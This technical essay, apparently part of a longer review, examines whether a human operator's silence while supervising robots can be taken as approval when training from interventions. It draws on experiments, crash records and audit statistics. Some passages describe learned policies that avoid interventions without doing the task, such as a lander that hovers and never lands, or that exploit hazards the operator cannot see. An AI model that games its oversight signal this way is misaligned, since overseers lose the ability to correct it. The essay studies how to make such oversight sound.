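*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that proposes an action and waits while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Inferring approval from silence is most defensible when the person is rational and knows how good the action would be, because they would then leave the robot on only if the action were at least as good as doing nothing.

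*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the machine different information. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

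| Value of running the code | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth +2. The user's agreement therefore shows that the computer runs version 2.0, but nothing about the code. Half the time, agreeing leads to a loss of 1, and such a case does not show that the user approved of running old code on a new system.

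The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which raises the average result from 1 to 1.75. A user who knows this rule can also infer from the question that the code is new, so agreement now always leads to a gain of 5. The user with version 2.0 makes the same choice under both rules, but that choice is reliable evidence about the action only under the second rule.

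The game assumes that asking has no drawbacks, that the person is rational and that there is only one decision. These assumptions don't hold during a long shift of watching robots. Still, the game suggests that an operator's go-ahead is more informative when the robot's request reflects something the operator can't see. If a robot asks only when its wrist sensor registers unexpected resistance, an operator who knows this can take the resistance into account before agreeing. An operator watching a robot that never asks gets no such hint, and may silently approve a jam that looks like a pause.

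## How often does silence reflect missing information?

No published study appears to have measured how often an operator's silence reflects missing information. The 87 percent in the worked example came from invented values. To calculate a real figure, researchers would need to know which silent stretches were unsafe, what the operator's screen showed during them, and whether the operator would have acted with a better view. The four closest experiments each supply only part of this information.

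| Study | People | Did the researchers plant errors? | Could people intervene? | What people could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | Yes | The robot itself, from beside it |
| *Q-OIL* | 8 | No | Yes | Two camera views |
| *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* | 27 | Yes | Once per scenario | Camera views, a map and status displays |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | No | No | Six video streams |

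### Errors missed in full view

The shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct measure, because the researchers planted the errors and could count the ones people left uncorrected. The robot was heading for failure in 1,920 of 3,840 trials. In half of these it aimed for a hole of the wrong color, and in the other half it missed the holes. People failed to correct about 3 percent of one robot's errors and 11 percent of the other's. When each person's first 32 trials are excluded, the figures fall to about 1 and 8 percent.

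The higher miss rate, 11.3 percent, probably belongs to the better robot, although the published labels assign it to the poorer one. The mismatch described earlier and the number of corrections both suggest this. The paper lists 1,411 corrections for the poorer robot, which made 1,440 errors. A miss rate of 2.8 percent would give about 1,410 corrections, including the needless ones, while a rate of 11.3 percent would give about 1,290.

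A poor camera view can't explain any of these misses, because the participants stood next to the arm. They couldn't tell which hole the robot had chosen until its movement revealed it, but otherwise the misses came from attention, judgment or reluctance. If remote operators let 30 percent of similar errors pass, an auditor would be wrong to blame the cameras for all of them.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

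*Q-OIL* looked at what makes people step in. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched one picture of the whole workspace and one close-up of the gripper. To measure progress, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate how promising each situation was, written V*(s), where a higher value means that success is closer. Progress over the last k steps is then

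V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}).

People tended to take over after stretches in which this difference was small or negative, and this held for every participant and task. But the quality of the robot's action at a single moment was nearly the same whether or not people intervened.

People were more likely to intervene when the robot stalled, but the link was weak. The researchers tested a rule that predicted an intervention whenever recent progress fell below a threshold. On data they had set aside for testing, the rule predicted 61 percent of the interventions, but only 17.5 percent of its predictions were correct. Random predictions made at the same overall rate as people's interventions were correct 8.4 percent of the time. A stall therefore roughly doubled the chance of an intervention, but at most of the moments the rule picked out, people stayed silent and let the robot carry on.

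The instructions may account for part of the result. The researchers asked participants to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the study's measure of value depends only on finishing the task. A robot that scraped a shelf without slowing down would have done well by both standards. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to a robot that makes good progress in an unsafe way.

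The tunnel-exploration study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did include an error of roughly this kind. Its 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each participant watched the same recorded run of a simulated robot until they intervened by placing a waypoint on the map. The novices intervened earliest, and their reasons included stalls, a nearby wall and the robot's return to ground it had already covered.

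In three of the four scenarios, the robot ended up stuck. In the fourth, it reached an intersection late in the run and went back into a long tunnel it had already explored, although a shorter, unexplored one was open. It kept moving, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. Their interface showed a map that grew as the robot explored and a line for its planned route, so the evidence was arguably on the screen. The participants who missed the mistake probably needed a better understanding of the map rather than another camera.

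However, we can't calculate a miss rate from "only a few." Each scenario ended at a participant's first intervention, so anyone who intervened before the wrong turn never saw it. One participant said the robot got stuck against a wall in this scenario, and they intervened after waiting 10 to 20 seconds for it to free itself. Some participants may also have noticed the wrong turn but thought it not worth their single intervention, because going back into an old tunnel wastes time without endangering anyone.

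### Errors without a stall

Both studies suggest that operators miss unsafe behavior when it is smooth, because it lacks the sign that most often prompts them to intervene. Neither study proves this, because records of interventions leave out the hazards that nobody acted on.

Suppose operators stop 90 hazards, 72 with a stall and 18 without one. The table shows two situations that would produce this record.

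| | Hazards with a stall | Share stopped | Hazards without a stall | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators notice both kinds equally well | 80 | 90% | 20 | 90% |
| Operators miss most of the smooth ones | 80 | 90% | 50 | 36% |

In both cases, 80 percent of the interventions follow a stall. Someone who saw only the interventions could not tell whether operators had missed 2 smooth hazards or 32.

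Even if operators do miss smooth hazards, missing information may not be the reason. An operator who has learned to watch for stalls might see the kitchen robot's elbow pass a centimeter from a jar in the middle of the picture and think nothing of it. In the probability formula, that habit would lower d, the chance of acting on a visible hazard, but leave v, the chance that the hazard is visible in time, unchanged, so a better camera would make little difference.

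Asking operators how confident they felt would not settle whether they lacked information either, because they may not know what they were missing. In the tunnel study, 19 people rated their confidence in their interventions on a ten-point scale. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. Yet the robot did not explore a significantly larger area after novices intervened than when it was left alone.

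### On the screen but not looked at

A hazard can appear on the screen without the operator looking at it. Zhou and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 people with no experience of the system while they watched eight minutes of video from two household robots. The viewers divided their attention unevenly among the six streams. Some looked mostly at a few streams while others looked more widely, and the pattern also changed from one setting to another.

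To find out what drew people's eyes from one robot to the other, the researchers calculated an attraction score for each activity by dividing the share of gaze shifts that occurred during the activity by the share of time it took up. If a robot spends 10 percent of the time closing its gripper and 15 percent of the shifts occur then, the score is 1.5. Fine hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1. Driving and standing idle scored below 1, which means people looked over at a robot less often during these activities than their duration would predict.

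In a kitchen, an operator could be watching one robot's fingers while the other robot's base rolls toward a bowl on the floor. Some participants realized afterward that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. One said they were bored while a robot was stuck and became interested again once it seemed to find a new object.

In *Q-OIL*, by contrast, takeovers clustered around stalls. The number of robots may explain the difference. Someone watching two robots may turn to the busier one and miss a stall they would have seen if they were watching only one. If so, operators who supervise a fleet may miss some stalls as well as smooth errors, though no experiment here tested this.

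Zhou and colleagues planted no faults and gave participants nothing to stop, so their study yields no miss rate. They also asked participants to talk to the robots aloud to keep them engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Tracking where operators look would still be useful in an audit. If an operator never looked near the stream that showed the sliding glass, the auditor can count the case as inattention. If the operator did look at it, the auditor still has to check whether the picture was clear enough to show the danger.

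### Hidden hazards on a simulated road

Driving research provides better evidence that visibility itself affects whether people step in. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator with a car that mostly drove itself. Six times during the drive, the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no warning. Three of the hazards, such as a construction zone, were in plain view. The other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle or an advertising board, were hidden at first, and the driver had to infer the danger from the object hiding it.

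Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed, or about 15 percent. They were more likely to take over when the hazard was visible from the start, and did so about 1.06 seconds earlier. If the published coefficient is a log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, the odds of a takeover were about nine times as high for visible hazards, with a 95 percent interval from 3.5 to 25.

The two sets of scenes differed in more than visibility, since a construction zone also behaves differently from a pedestrian. The same experiment's comparison between day and night isolates visibility better. Half the drivers met the same hazards at the same moments on the same road, but in the dark. The poorer view led to more silence, as these drivers were less likely to take over, and those who did were about 0.59 seconds later.

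The participants sat in a car cabin facing a 210-degree projection, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for someone who watches a kitchen on a monitor. They were also unusually well prepared, since each had practiced with one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive. An operator who has watched a robot behave well for weeks would probably miss more failures.

### What fleet records contain

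Real operations could provide much better numbers, but little of the relevant data is public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for their assistance rates and got none. It calls Tesla's refusal especially concerning because Tesla lets its remote operators drive the cars. Even a published assistance rate would count only the times a car requested help or a person intervened, not the dangers that neither detected.

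*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that operators, or software trained to decide when to call them, detect every unsafe state. It recommends that reports on human oversight state what triggers a person's involvement, who has the authority to respond and how quickly that person can act. A company could publish all of this without giving away its technology. But readers could not interpret operators' silence unless the company also published how many hours operators watched without stepping in and what a later review of those hours found.

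The public record contains some errors by remote staff. The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

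The NTSB published this account as preliminary on March 3, 2026, and its page still gave no probable cause in September. The agent's picture may not have shown the lights, or it may have shown them clearly and the agent misread it. Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, but did not conclude that it had. The office also notes that every company had assured it that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, though in Austin the car followed the agent's wrong answer.

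This was a wrong answer to a direct question, so it doesn't help us estimate how often silence hides danger. It does show how an error can be discovered when someone else has a camera on the scene. The bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year. A robot that knocks a jar inside a private cupboard is unlikely to be on anyone else's camera.

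Tesla has reported three collisions while remote operators were driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes the company's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
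| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A "hidden tree stump" on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

Tesla described the stump as "hidden", which may mean that the cameras failed to show it or that a driver in the car would have missed it too. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that in both Austin collisions a safety monitor was behind the wheel, with no passengers on board. The monitors had a direct view of the road, but the cars still hit the fence and the barricade. Neither article reports whether the monitors tried to brake.

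These three cases are errors in continuous control, so they involve no silence. We also can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how often Tesla's operators drive. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is because the reports cover only crashes, so they omit cases where an operator frees a stuck car without hitting anything. Crash reports also omit any unsafe silence that does no visible damage.

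### Auditing a thousand silent stretches

Suppose a company audits a random sample of 1,000 stretches of operator silence from its logs. Reviewers check each stretch using the force and motor readings and the footage from every camera, including those the operator didn't have open. They judge 10 of the stretches unsafe.

Other reviewers then watch a recording of the operator's screen, with the original delay and compression, and decide whether each hazard was visible in time. They conclude that 8 of the 10 hazards did not appear in the operator's view. The audit gives two estimates, one much more precise than the other.

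| Question | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the silence was unsafe? | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5–1.8% |
| How much of the unsafe silence was due to missing information? | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |

The intervals come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. The upper limit of 1.8 percent, for example, is the true rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain 10 or fewer unsafe stretches only 2.5 percent of the time. The interval for the second question is so wide because it is based on only ten cases. Even after reviewing 1,000 stretches, the company could not rule out that operators had missed more than half of the visible hazards.

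To estimate a share near 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, it would need about

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

unsafe stretches. At one in a hundred, that means reviewing about 6,100 silent ones. If each takes a minute, the work grows from about 17 hours to 102, which is affordable for a company with a fleet.

The company can save effort by sampling more heavily where it expects unsafe behavior. In the earlier example, silent stretches inside cupboards made up a tenth of the total and had an 8 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with about 0.1 percent elsewhere. A random sample of 1,000 stretches would include about 100 from cupboards, of which about 8 would be unsafe. A sample of 500 cupboard stretches and 500 others would include about 40 unsafe ones from cupboards. The company would then have to weight the two groups by their real share of running time, or it would greatly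 overstate the danger across the fleet.

Several things can go wrong with such an audit, and they don't all push the result in the same direction.

If reviewers wrongly call 0.5 percent of the safe stretches unsafe, they add about 5 false cases to the 10 real ones, so a second reviewer should check every stretch that the first one flags. Someone who knows that the glass fell will also find warning signs in the picture that meant little at the time, and will blame the operator too readily. To limit this hindsight bias, the reviewers who watch the operator's screen should see safe and unsafe stretches mixed together, in clips that stop before the outcome.

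The sample may also contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose the 1,000 stretches come from 50 robots, with 20 from each. Stretches from one robot share a camera position and a kitchen, so their hazards tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between two stretches from the same robot is 0.1, the sample is worth only

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345

independent stretches, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table. All 8 hidden hazards might even come from one badly mounted camera. That would be useful to know, but it would say little about the rest of the fleet.

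Finally, reviewers can't find a hazard that no sensor recorded. If the robot has no camera or force sensor near its elbow, a light elbow collision will look safe to both the operator and the reviewers. The audit therefore understates the number of hazards and the share that operators missed for lack of information. Five such collisions in the sample would raise the true number from 10 to 15 and the share from 80 to 87 percent.

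### Planted faults and withheld views

An audit can show that a hazard was hidden from the operator, but not that the operator would have acted on it if it had been visible. If operators act on 90 percent of the hazards they can see, a complete view would have prevented about 7 of the 8 hidden cases. Researchers need an experiment to measure this directly.

One way to find out is to plant faults and count how many the operators stop. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used this design in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car silently steered toward a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position among the other vehicles so that participants would not learn where to look. But people who see a failure in every trial soon learn to expect one. For robot supervision, slipping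 an occasional recorded fault into an ordinary shift would be more realistic, and it would not risk any real damage.

Planted faults also make the audit more informative. Suppose operators stop 108 of 200 planted faults, or 54 percent, and an audit finds that 92 of every 10,000 stretches the robot runs are both unsafe and silent. If the planted faults resemble the real ones, those 92 are the 46 percent of unsafe stretches that operators fail to stop. The total number of unsafe stretches is then 92 / 0.46, or 200 in 10,000, which the company could not work out from its log of takeovers. However, the planted faults may not resemble the real ones, because engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and they are least likely to think of faults in a blind spot nobody has noticed.

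Researchers could hide one view at random to test whether operators stay silent because they can't see a problem or because they fail to respond to it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that varied which senses people could use. Eighteen people monitored simulated vehicles and drones for hazards using screens alone, a vibrating vest alone, or both, with the order rotated so that each arrangement came first for a third of them. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest, even when the screens were off, than with the screens alone. But the paper cites earlier work in which such self-ratings tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge, so an experiment on silence would have to count the hazards people stopped.

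*EgoOddball* (2026) proposes tests for automated failure detectors that would also suit human supervisors. Researchers would mask part of the image, replace the image with an old one, or remove it, while the robot's physical movement stays the same. For a person, the masked image would imitate a blind spot, and the old one a delay or frozen screen.

Suppose researchers show operators 200 recorded runs in which the robot's elbow is about to hit a jar. The operators can see the elbow through a side camera in a random half of the runs.

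| | Runs | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the side view | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Without the side view | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The side view raises the share of collisions that operators stop by 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 38 to 62. Of the 70 misses without the view, about 20 would have happened even with it, so the missing view accounts for the other 50, or 71 percent. This assumes that the extra picture never distracts an operator from a collision they would otherwise have stopped. If it sometimes does, the view would have prevented more than 50 of the misses, and distraction would have caused some of the 20 that occur with it.

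The 71 percent would apply only to elbow collisions with this camera and these operators. A company would need a separate comparison for each view it is considering adding, and for force and status displays. It should run these tests on recordings, or with another person watching every view of the live robot and ready to stop it, because hiding a camera during normal work would create the danger the test is meant to measure.

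## How can a learning system allow for what the operator could not see?

If an experiment shows that operators miss most elbow collisions because they have no side view, a company can install another camera. But its training data will still contain thousands of stretches from before the change in which the operator gave no feedback. To separate the informative stretches from the rest, a learning method needs a record of what was on the operator's screen.

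### Keeping a copy of the operator's view

A training record can easily leave out what the operator could see. At each step, Korkmaz and Bıyık store the state, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state. An engineer could use such a record to find where the robot's elbow was, but not whether the operator could see it.

A fuller record would keep the video as the operator received it, after any compression, blurring or freezing, along with the windows open on the screen, the alerts and the force signals. An hour of this video takes up 0.9 gigabytes at 2 megabits per second. The robot's original video can't replace it, because the original may show a cable or a child's hand that the operator's copy didn't.

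The record also needs to include when the camera took each picture, when the picture appeared on the screen, and when any command left the operator and reached the robot. With ten records a second and the 1.5-second total delay from the earlier example, a hazard that first appears at step 50 can't lead to a takeover before step 65, so a system should wait until then before counting step 50 as approved. If the operator takes over at step 58 for some other reason, the record can't show whether they would have objected to step 50.

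### Accepted, rejected and unknown

With this record, a system can use three labels instead of two. A step is "accepted" if the operator stayed silent and would have seen a hazard in time. It is "rejected" if it led the operator to intervene or a sensor recorded a violation. Every other step is "unknown". In the cupboard example, if the elbow leaves the picture at step 4, steps 4 to 6 change from "good" to "unknown".

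Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, drew a similar distinction when they labeled 1,117 videos of real robots at work. One set of labels records which task conditions hold at each moment, and another records whether the camera's view gives sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. More than a third of the single views were labeled partial or insufficient. The cameras were on a test platform, so the figure doesn't carry over to an operator's screen, but it suggests that "unknown" could be a common label.

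Software could fill in some of the unknown labels if it received pictures that the operator didn't have. Liang and colleagues tested 27 automatic evaluators, and none could report that evidence was missing. When a view showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared two pictures at a time still reported progress. Extra cameras helped some evaluators. Five that had a separate input for each camera did better with one poor view and two other views than with one good view alone.

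Other steps become clear later. *ARS* (2026), which describes a system for scoring recorded robot runs, gives the example of an apparent grasp that can be confirmed as secure only when the robot lifts or carries the object. A system could label the grasp "unknown" at first and revise the label after the lift.

The simplest way to train on the remaining unknown steps is to skip them. Another is positive-unlabeled learning, the approach to missing labels described earlier. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies it to robot rewards without needing any labeled failures. If η is the share of unlabeled examples that are in fact acceptable, then for any feature of the robot's behavior,

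(1 − η) × rate among failures = rate among unlabeled − η × rate among accepted.

For example, fast elbow swings might occur in 30 percent of unknown steps and 25 percent of accepted ones. If η is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.30 − 0.225 = 0.075. Dividing by 1 − η, or 0.1, shows that 75 percent of the failures involve a fast swing. If η is 0.8, the share falls to 50 percent. The result depends heavily on η, which the 2020 study simply set to 0.5.

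The calculation also assumes that the steps the operator accepted resemble the acceptable steps among the unknown ones. If fast swings are more common inside cupboards, where the view is poor, the method will count ordinary cupboard work as failure.

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats a run as potentially unsafe if it earns more reward than the expert demonstrations. For example, a robot that empties a cupboard faster than any demonstrator may have taken a shortcut and hit a jar that the demonstrators avoided.

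### A weight for visibility

Three labels are crude when a hazard is half visible. A system could instead multiply the "good enough" loss that Spencer and colleagues use by a visibility weight w, the chance that the operator would have seen a hazard in time. The loss for a silent step becomes

w × max(0, Q(s, a) − B).

A low weight changes nothing in the original cupboard example, because the loss for the path through the jar was already zero. It makes the operator's silence count for less, but it provides no evidence that the path is bad.

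The weight w matters once other evidence has raised the path's cost. Suppose an operator with a side camera once stopped the elbow, and training raised the path's cost to 0.2. The detour's cost is 0.1, so the policy now takes the detour. But the training data still includes older recordings of the path in which the operator stayed silent, and each time training uses one, the path's cost falls by 0.05 × w.

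| Visibility weight | Cost after three silent recordings | Recordings until the policy returns to the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 21 |
| 0 | 0.2 | Never |

The earlier correction doesn't stop this, because it only requires the cost to stay above the threshold B, which is 0 here. A small weight delays the mistake, but the policy still returns to the path if there are many silent recordings.

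A single weight per step is also too coarse. At step 4, the operator might have had a 90 percent chance of noticing that the robot was reaching for the wrong object, a 10 percent chance of noticing too tight a grip, and no chance of noticing the elbow. The system would need a separate judgment and weight for each kind of hazard. Software can estimate some of these weights by checking which parts of the arm are in the picture, but engineers must first think of the hazard. If nobody has considered that the elbow might hit something, the software will give the step a weight near 1 because the gripper is in clear view.

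Weighting also skews the training data toward places that are easy to see. If 900 stretches take place at an open counter with a visibility of 0.9 and 100 in cupboards with a visibility of 0.1, about 810 of the counter stretches and 10 of the cupboard stretches would count as judged. The cupboards' share of the data would fall from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, and the policy would learn little about working in them.

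Researchers who study recommendation systems have a similar problem, because people choose which films to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) borrows a method from causal inference and survey sampling that divides each observation by its chance of being observed, as in the earlier correction of takeover rates. Here, each of the 10 judged cupboard stretches would count ten times, restoring the total to 100. The estimate would be unstable, because one more or one fewer unsafe stretch among the ten would change the estimated danger in cupboards by 10 percentage points. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) lists this high variance as an unsolved problem, along with the method's dependence on accurate estimates of those chances of being observed.

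This correction fails where visibility is zero, as it does with takeover rates. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) notes the same limit for ratings.

### An operator who acts on the screen

A more ambitious approach is to change the model of the person. In the model by Korkmaz and Bıyık, the chance of an intervention depends on the gap in value between the human's action and the expected robot action in the true state. For a remote operator, it could depend on the average gap given the view:

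P(intervene) = Φ(E[gap | view] − c).

Suppose the gap is 10 if there is a jar beside the elbow and 0 if there isn't, the effort cost c is 1, and the operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a jar. The average gap is then 0.5, so the chance of silence is about 69 percent whether or not the jar is there. If the operator stays silent when there is a hidden jar, the training loss is only 0.37. The original model, which uses the true state, gives that silence almost no probability. Its loss is about 44, which pushes the learner toward treating collisions with jars as harmless.

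Such a model also needs memory. Participants in *Q-OIL* responded to progress over a stretch of time, so the paper uses a simulated supervisor that intervenes with one probability when recent progress is low and another when it isn't. This supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in exactly the same order as real people did. It measures progress in the true state, but a model of a remote operator would have to measure progress as it appears on screen, where a frozen picture can look like a stall.

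People also mean different things by silence. Loftin and Roberts found that some people training a learning program praise more readily than they punish, while others do the reverse. If a trainer usually praises correct actions, their silence suggests that the program made a mistake. Loftin and Roberts's algorithm models these habits, and a robot company could fit a separate model to each operator.

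Even an accurate model may show that an operator's silence is weak approval. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The operator gains 430 points if the retrieval is safe and loses 840 if it is harmful in a way that only the robot can detect. An operator who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent expects to gain 49 points, so lets the robot proceed. The record would show no objection, even though the operator thought the action had a 30 percent chance of causing harm.

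The learning system also has to know what operators believe. Lang and colleagues represent a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for complex settings. Lang and Forré instead use a short list of features and how strongly the operator believes each is present. They prove that feedback determines the operator's values if the beliefs produced by different observations cover the feature combinations that can occur.

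The cupboard shows how this works. Let r be the value of reaching the mug and x the value of an elbow collision. With the usual view, the operator believes there is a 5 percent chance of a collision, and the operator's choices suggest that the run is worth 0.5. With a side camera that shows a collision, they suggest −9. This gives two equations:

r + 0.05x = 0.5
r + x = −9

The solution is r = 1 and x = −10. With only the usual view, there would be one equation and two unknowns, however many runs the operator watched. A few judgments made with a better view can therefore clarify what it meant when the operator stayed silent in the many runs watched with the usual view.

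This depends on the 5 percent being right. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to approximate human beliefs, but leave testing to future work. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learning system, rather than the person, has a partial view. They distinguish two sources of error, having few human comparisons and having a wrong model of the hidden state. More comparisons reduce only the first. They probably wouldn't reduce the error from a wrong model of the operator's beliefs either.

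### Sensor readings and direct questions

When a robot makes contact with something, the system can often avoid guessing what the operator believed. The cupboard robot's motors recorded the impact at step 4. If the system uses that reading to label the step "bad", the policy learns to take the detour, as in the earlier calculation. Neither an "unknown" label nor a visibility weight could teach it to do so.

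Engineers still have to decide which contacts are bad, because a robot that puts away dishes touches things all day. They might reject any sharp force at the elbow but allow some at the fingers, up to a limit. When a sensor registers nothing, that should count as evidence only that the hazards it can detect are absent. For example, motor readings would show a blow from a jar, but not that the robot had picked up drain cleaner.

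For errors like that, the system can ask a person. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments based on partial views, which are easy to get, with a few based on full views, which are harder to get. The person needs the extra view because an operator who sees the same recording of the gripper again will probably approve it again. The system will then become confident that the behavior was correct, when before it had only the weak evidence of the operator's silence.

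Answering questions also takes the operator's attention away from live robots. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each of 30 questions in a shift, the robots go unwatched for ten minutes, unless the operator answers after the shift or someone else does. The system should therefore ask about stretches where an answer would change the training, such as those where a sensor reading suggests a problem but the operator reported none.

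### Many ways to avoid an intervention

The remedies so far are meant to improve the labels. Pronovost and colleagues instead ask what a policy should do when the labels leave many possibilities open. Their lunar lander, described earlier, avoided its supervisor's interventions by staying away from the ground.

A policy can be described by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The achievable visit frequencies, plotted as points, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The expected number of interventions is a linear function of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest expected interventions make up a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger.

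If a lander can only land, hover or crash, the possible mixtures of these options form a triangle. If the supervisor intervenes only before crashes, no policy on the edge between "land" and "hover" leads to an intervention, so a method that only avoids interventions gives no basis for preferring landing to hovering. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative if all the policies that avoid them do about equally well at the real task.

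RLIF, the method that gives a penalty for each intervention, also favors randomness among otherwise equal actions. In the triangle, it would land half the time and hover half the time. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, π₀, which may come from imitating demonstrations. At each step, RIFT tries to maximize

−φ(s, a) − ω D(π, π₀),

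where φ is the chance of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the prior policy's, and ω sets how much that matters. If the prior policy lands 60 percent of the time, hovers 10 percent and crashes 30 percent, RIFT with a very small ω removes the crashes and keeps the other two in proportion. It lands about 86 percent of the time.

The researchers prove that RIFT's policy never has a higher expected intervention rate than the prior policy. They also tested both methods with simulated supervisors that intervened late, failed to intervene when needed, or stopped the lander needlessly.

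| Supervisor in the lunar lander test | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of due interventions, per step | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of due interventions, per step | 20% | 95% |
| Would needlessly stop 99% of typical successful runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's results under delay and missed interventions are impressive, but both tests are easier than a real blind spot. When an episode ended before a delayed intervention arrived, the simulation applied it at the last step, so the delay never caused an intervention to be lost, unlike in the earlier case of the wobbling glass.

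The missed interventions were also random. If a lander spends 20 steps in a dangerous condition, a supervisor who misses 99 percent of them still has an 18 percent chance of stopping it, and after many runs the policy has received penalties for every kind of danger. An operator who can't see the robot's elbow, however, never stops an elbow collision. According to the researchers' analysis, the average penalty shrinks in proportion to the miss rate, so at a miss rate of 100 percent there is no penalty.

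One experiment with RIFT resembles this case. When the simulated supervisor responded only to horizontal motion, RIFT's failures came from crashing into the ground, which those interventions didn't cover. For hazards the operator can't see, RIFT has only the prior policy to guide it. That could help if the people who gave the demonstrations stood beside the robot and kept its elbow clear of jars. If they worked through the same head camera as the operator, the prior policy may already include the collisions. In another test, RIFT was given a prior policy trained only to avoid interventions. That policy succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

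They also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies is best for every task. Designers could add a preference for staying in view. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an action as interfering if another action has the same effects and immediate reward but gives the person more information. If two paths into the cupboard are equally good, a small penalty for interference would favor the one that keeps the elbow in the picture. Operators could then object to what they saw, so their silence would be stronger evidence of approval.

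### The case for the simple assumption

Treating silence as approval requires no screen recordings, belief models or extra questions, and most of the labels it produces may well be right. In the earlier example of 10,000 stretches, 9,702 of the 9,794 silent ones were safe. Skipping the blind 40 percent of stretches would remove 80 of the 92 wrong approvals, but also about 3,880 correct ones, or about 49 for every wrong one removed.

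Those correct approvals are useful. The small car kept weaving after training that left out its uncorrected driving. Similarly, a robot that learned about cupboards only from the few steps an operator could see clearly might become clumsy in them.

The defense is strongest when mistakes are minor and scattered. If the 80 hidden hazards are 80 different small bumps, 3,880 examples of smooth movement probably matter more. But if all 80 are the same elbow hitting the same shelf, they consistently train the policy to repeat that collision.

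A system can also copy the silent stretches as examples of smooth movement without letting silence in a blind stretch lower the penalty for a movement that an operator or a sensor has rejected. In the weighting example, the penalty for the path through the jar would then stay at 0.2, and the policy would keep taking the detour.
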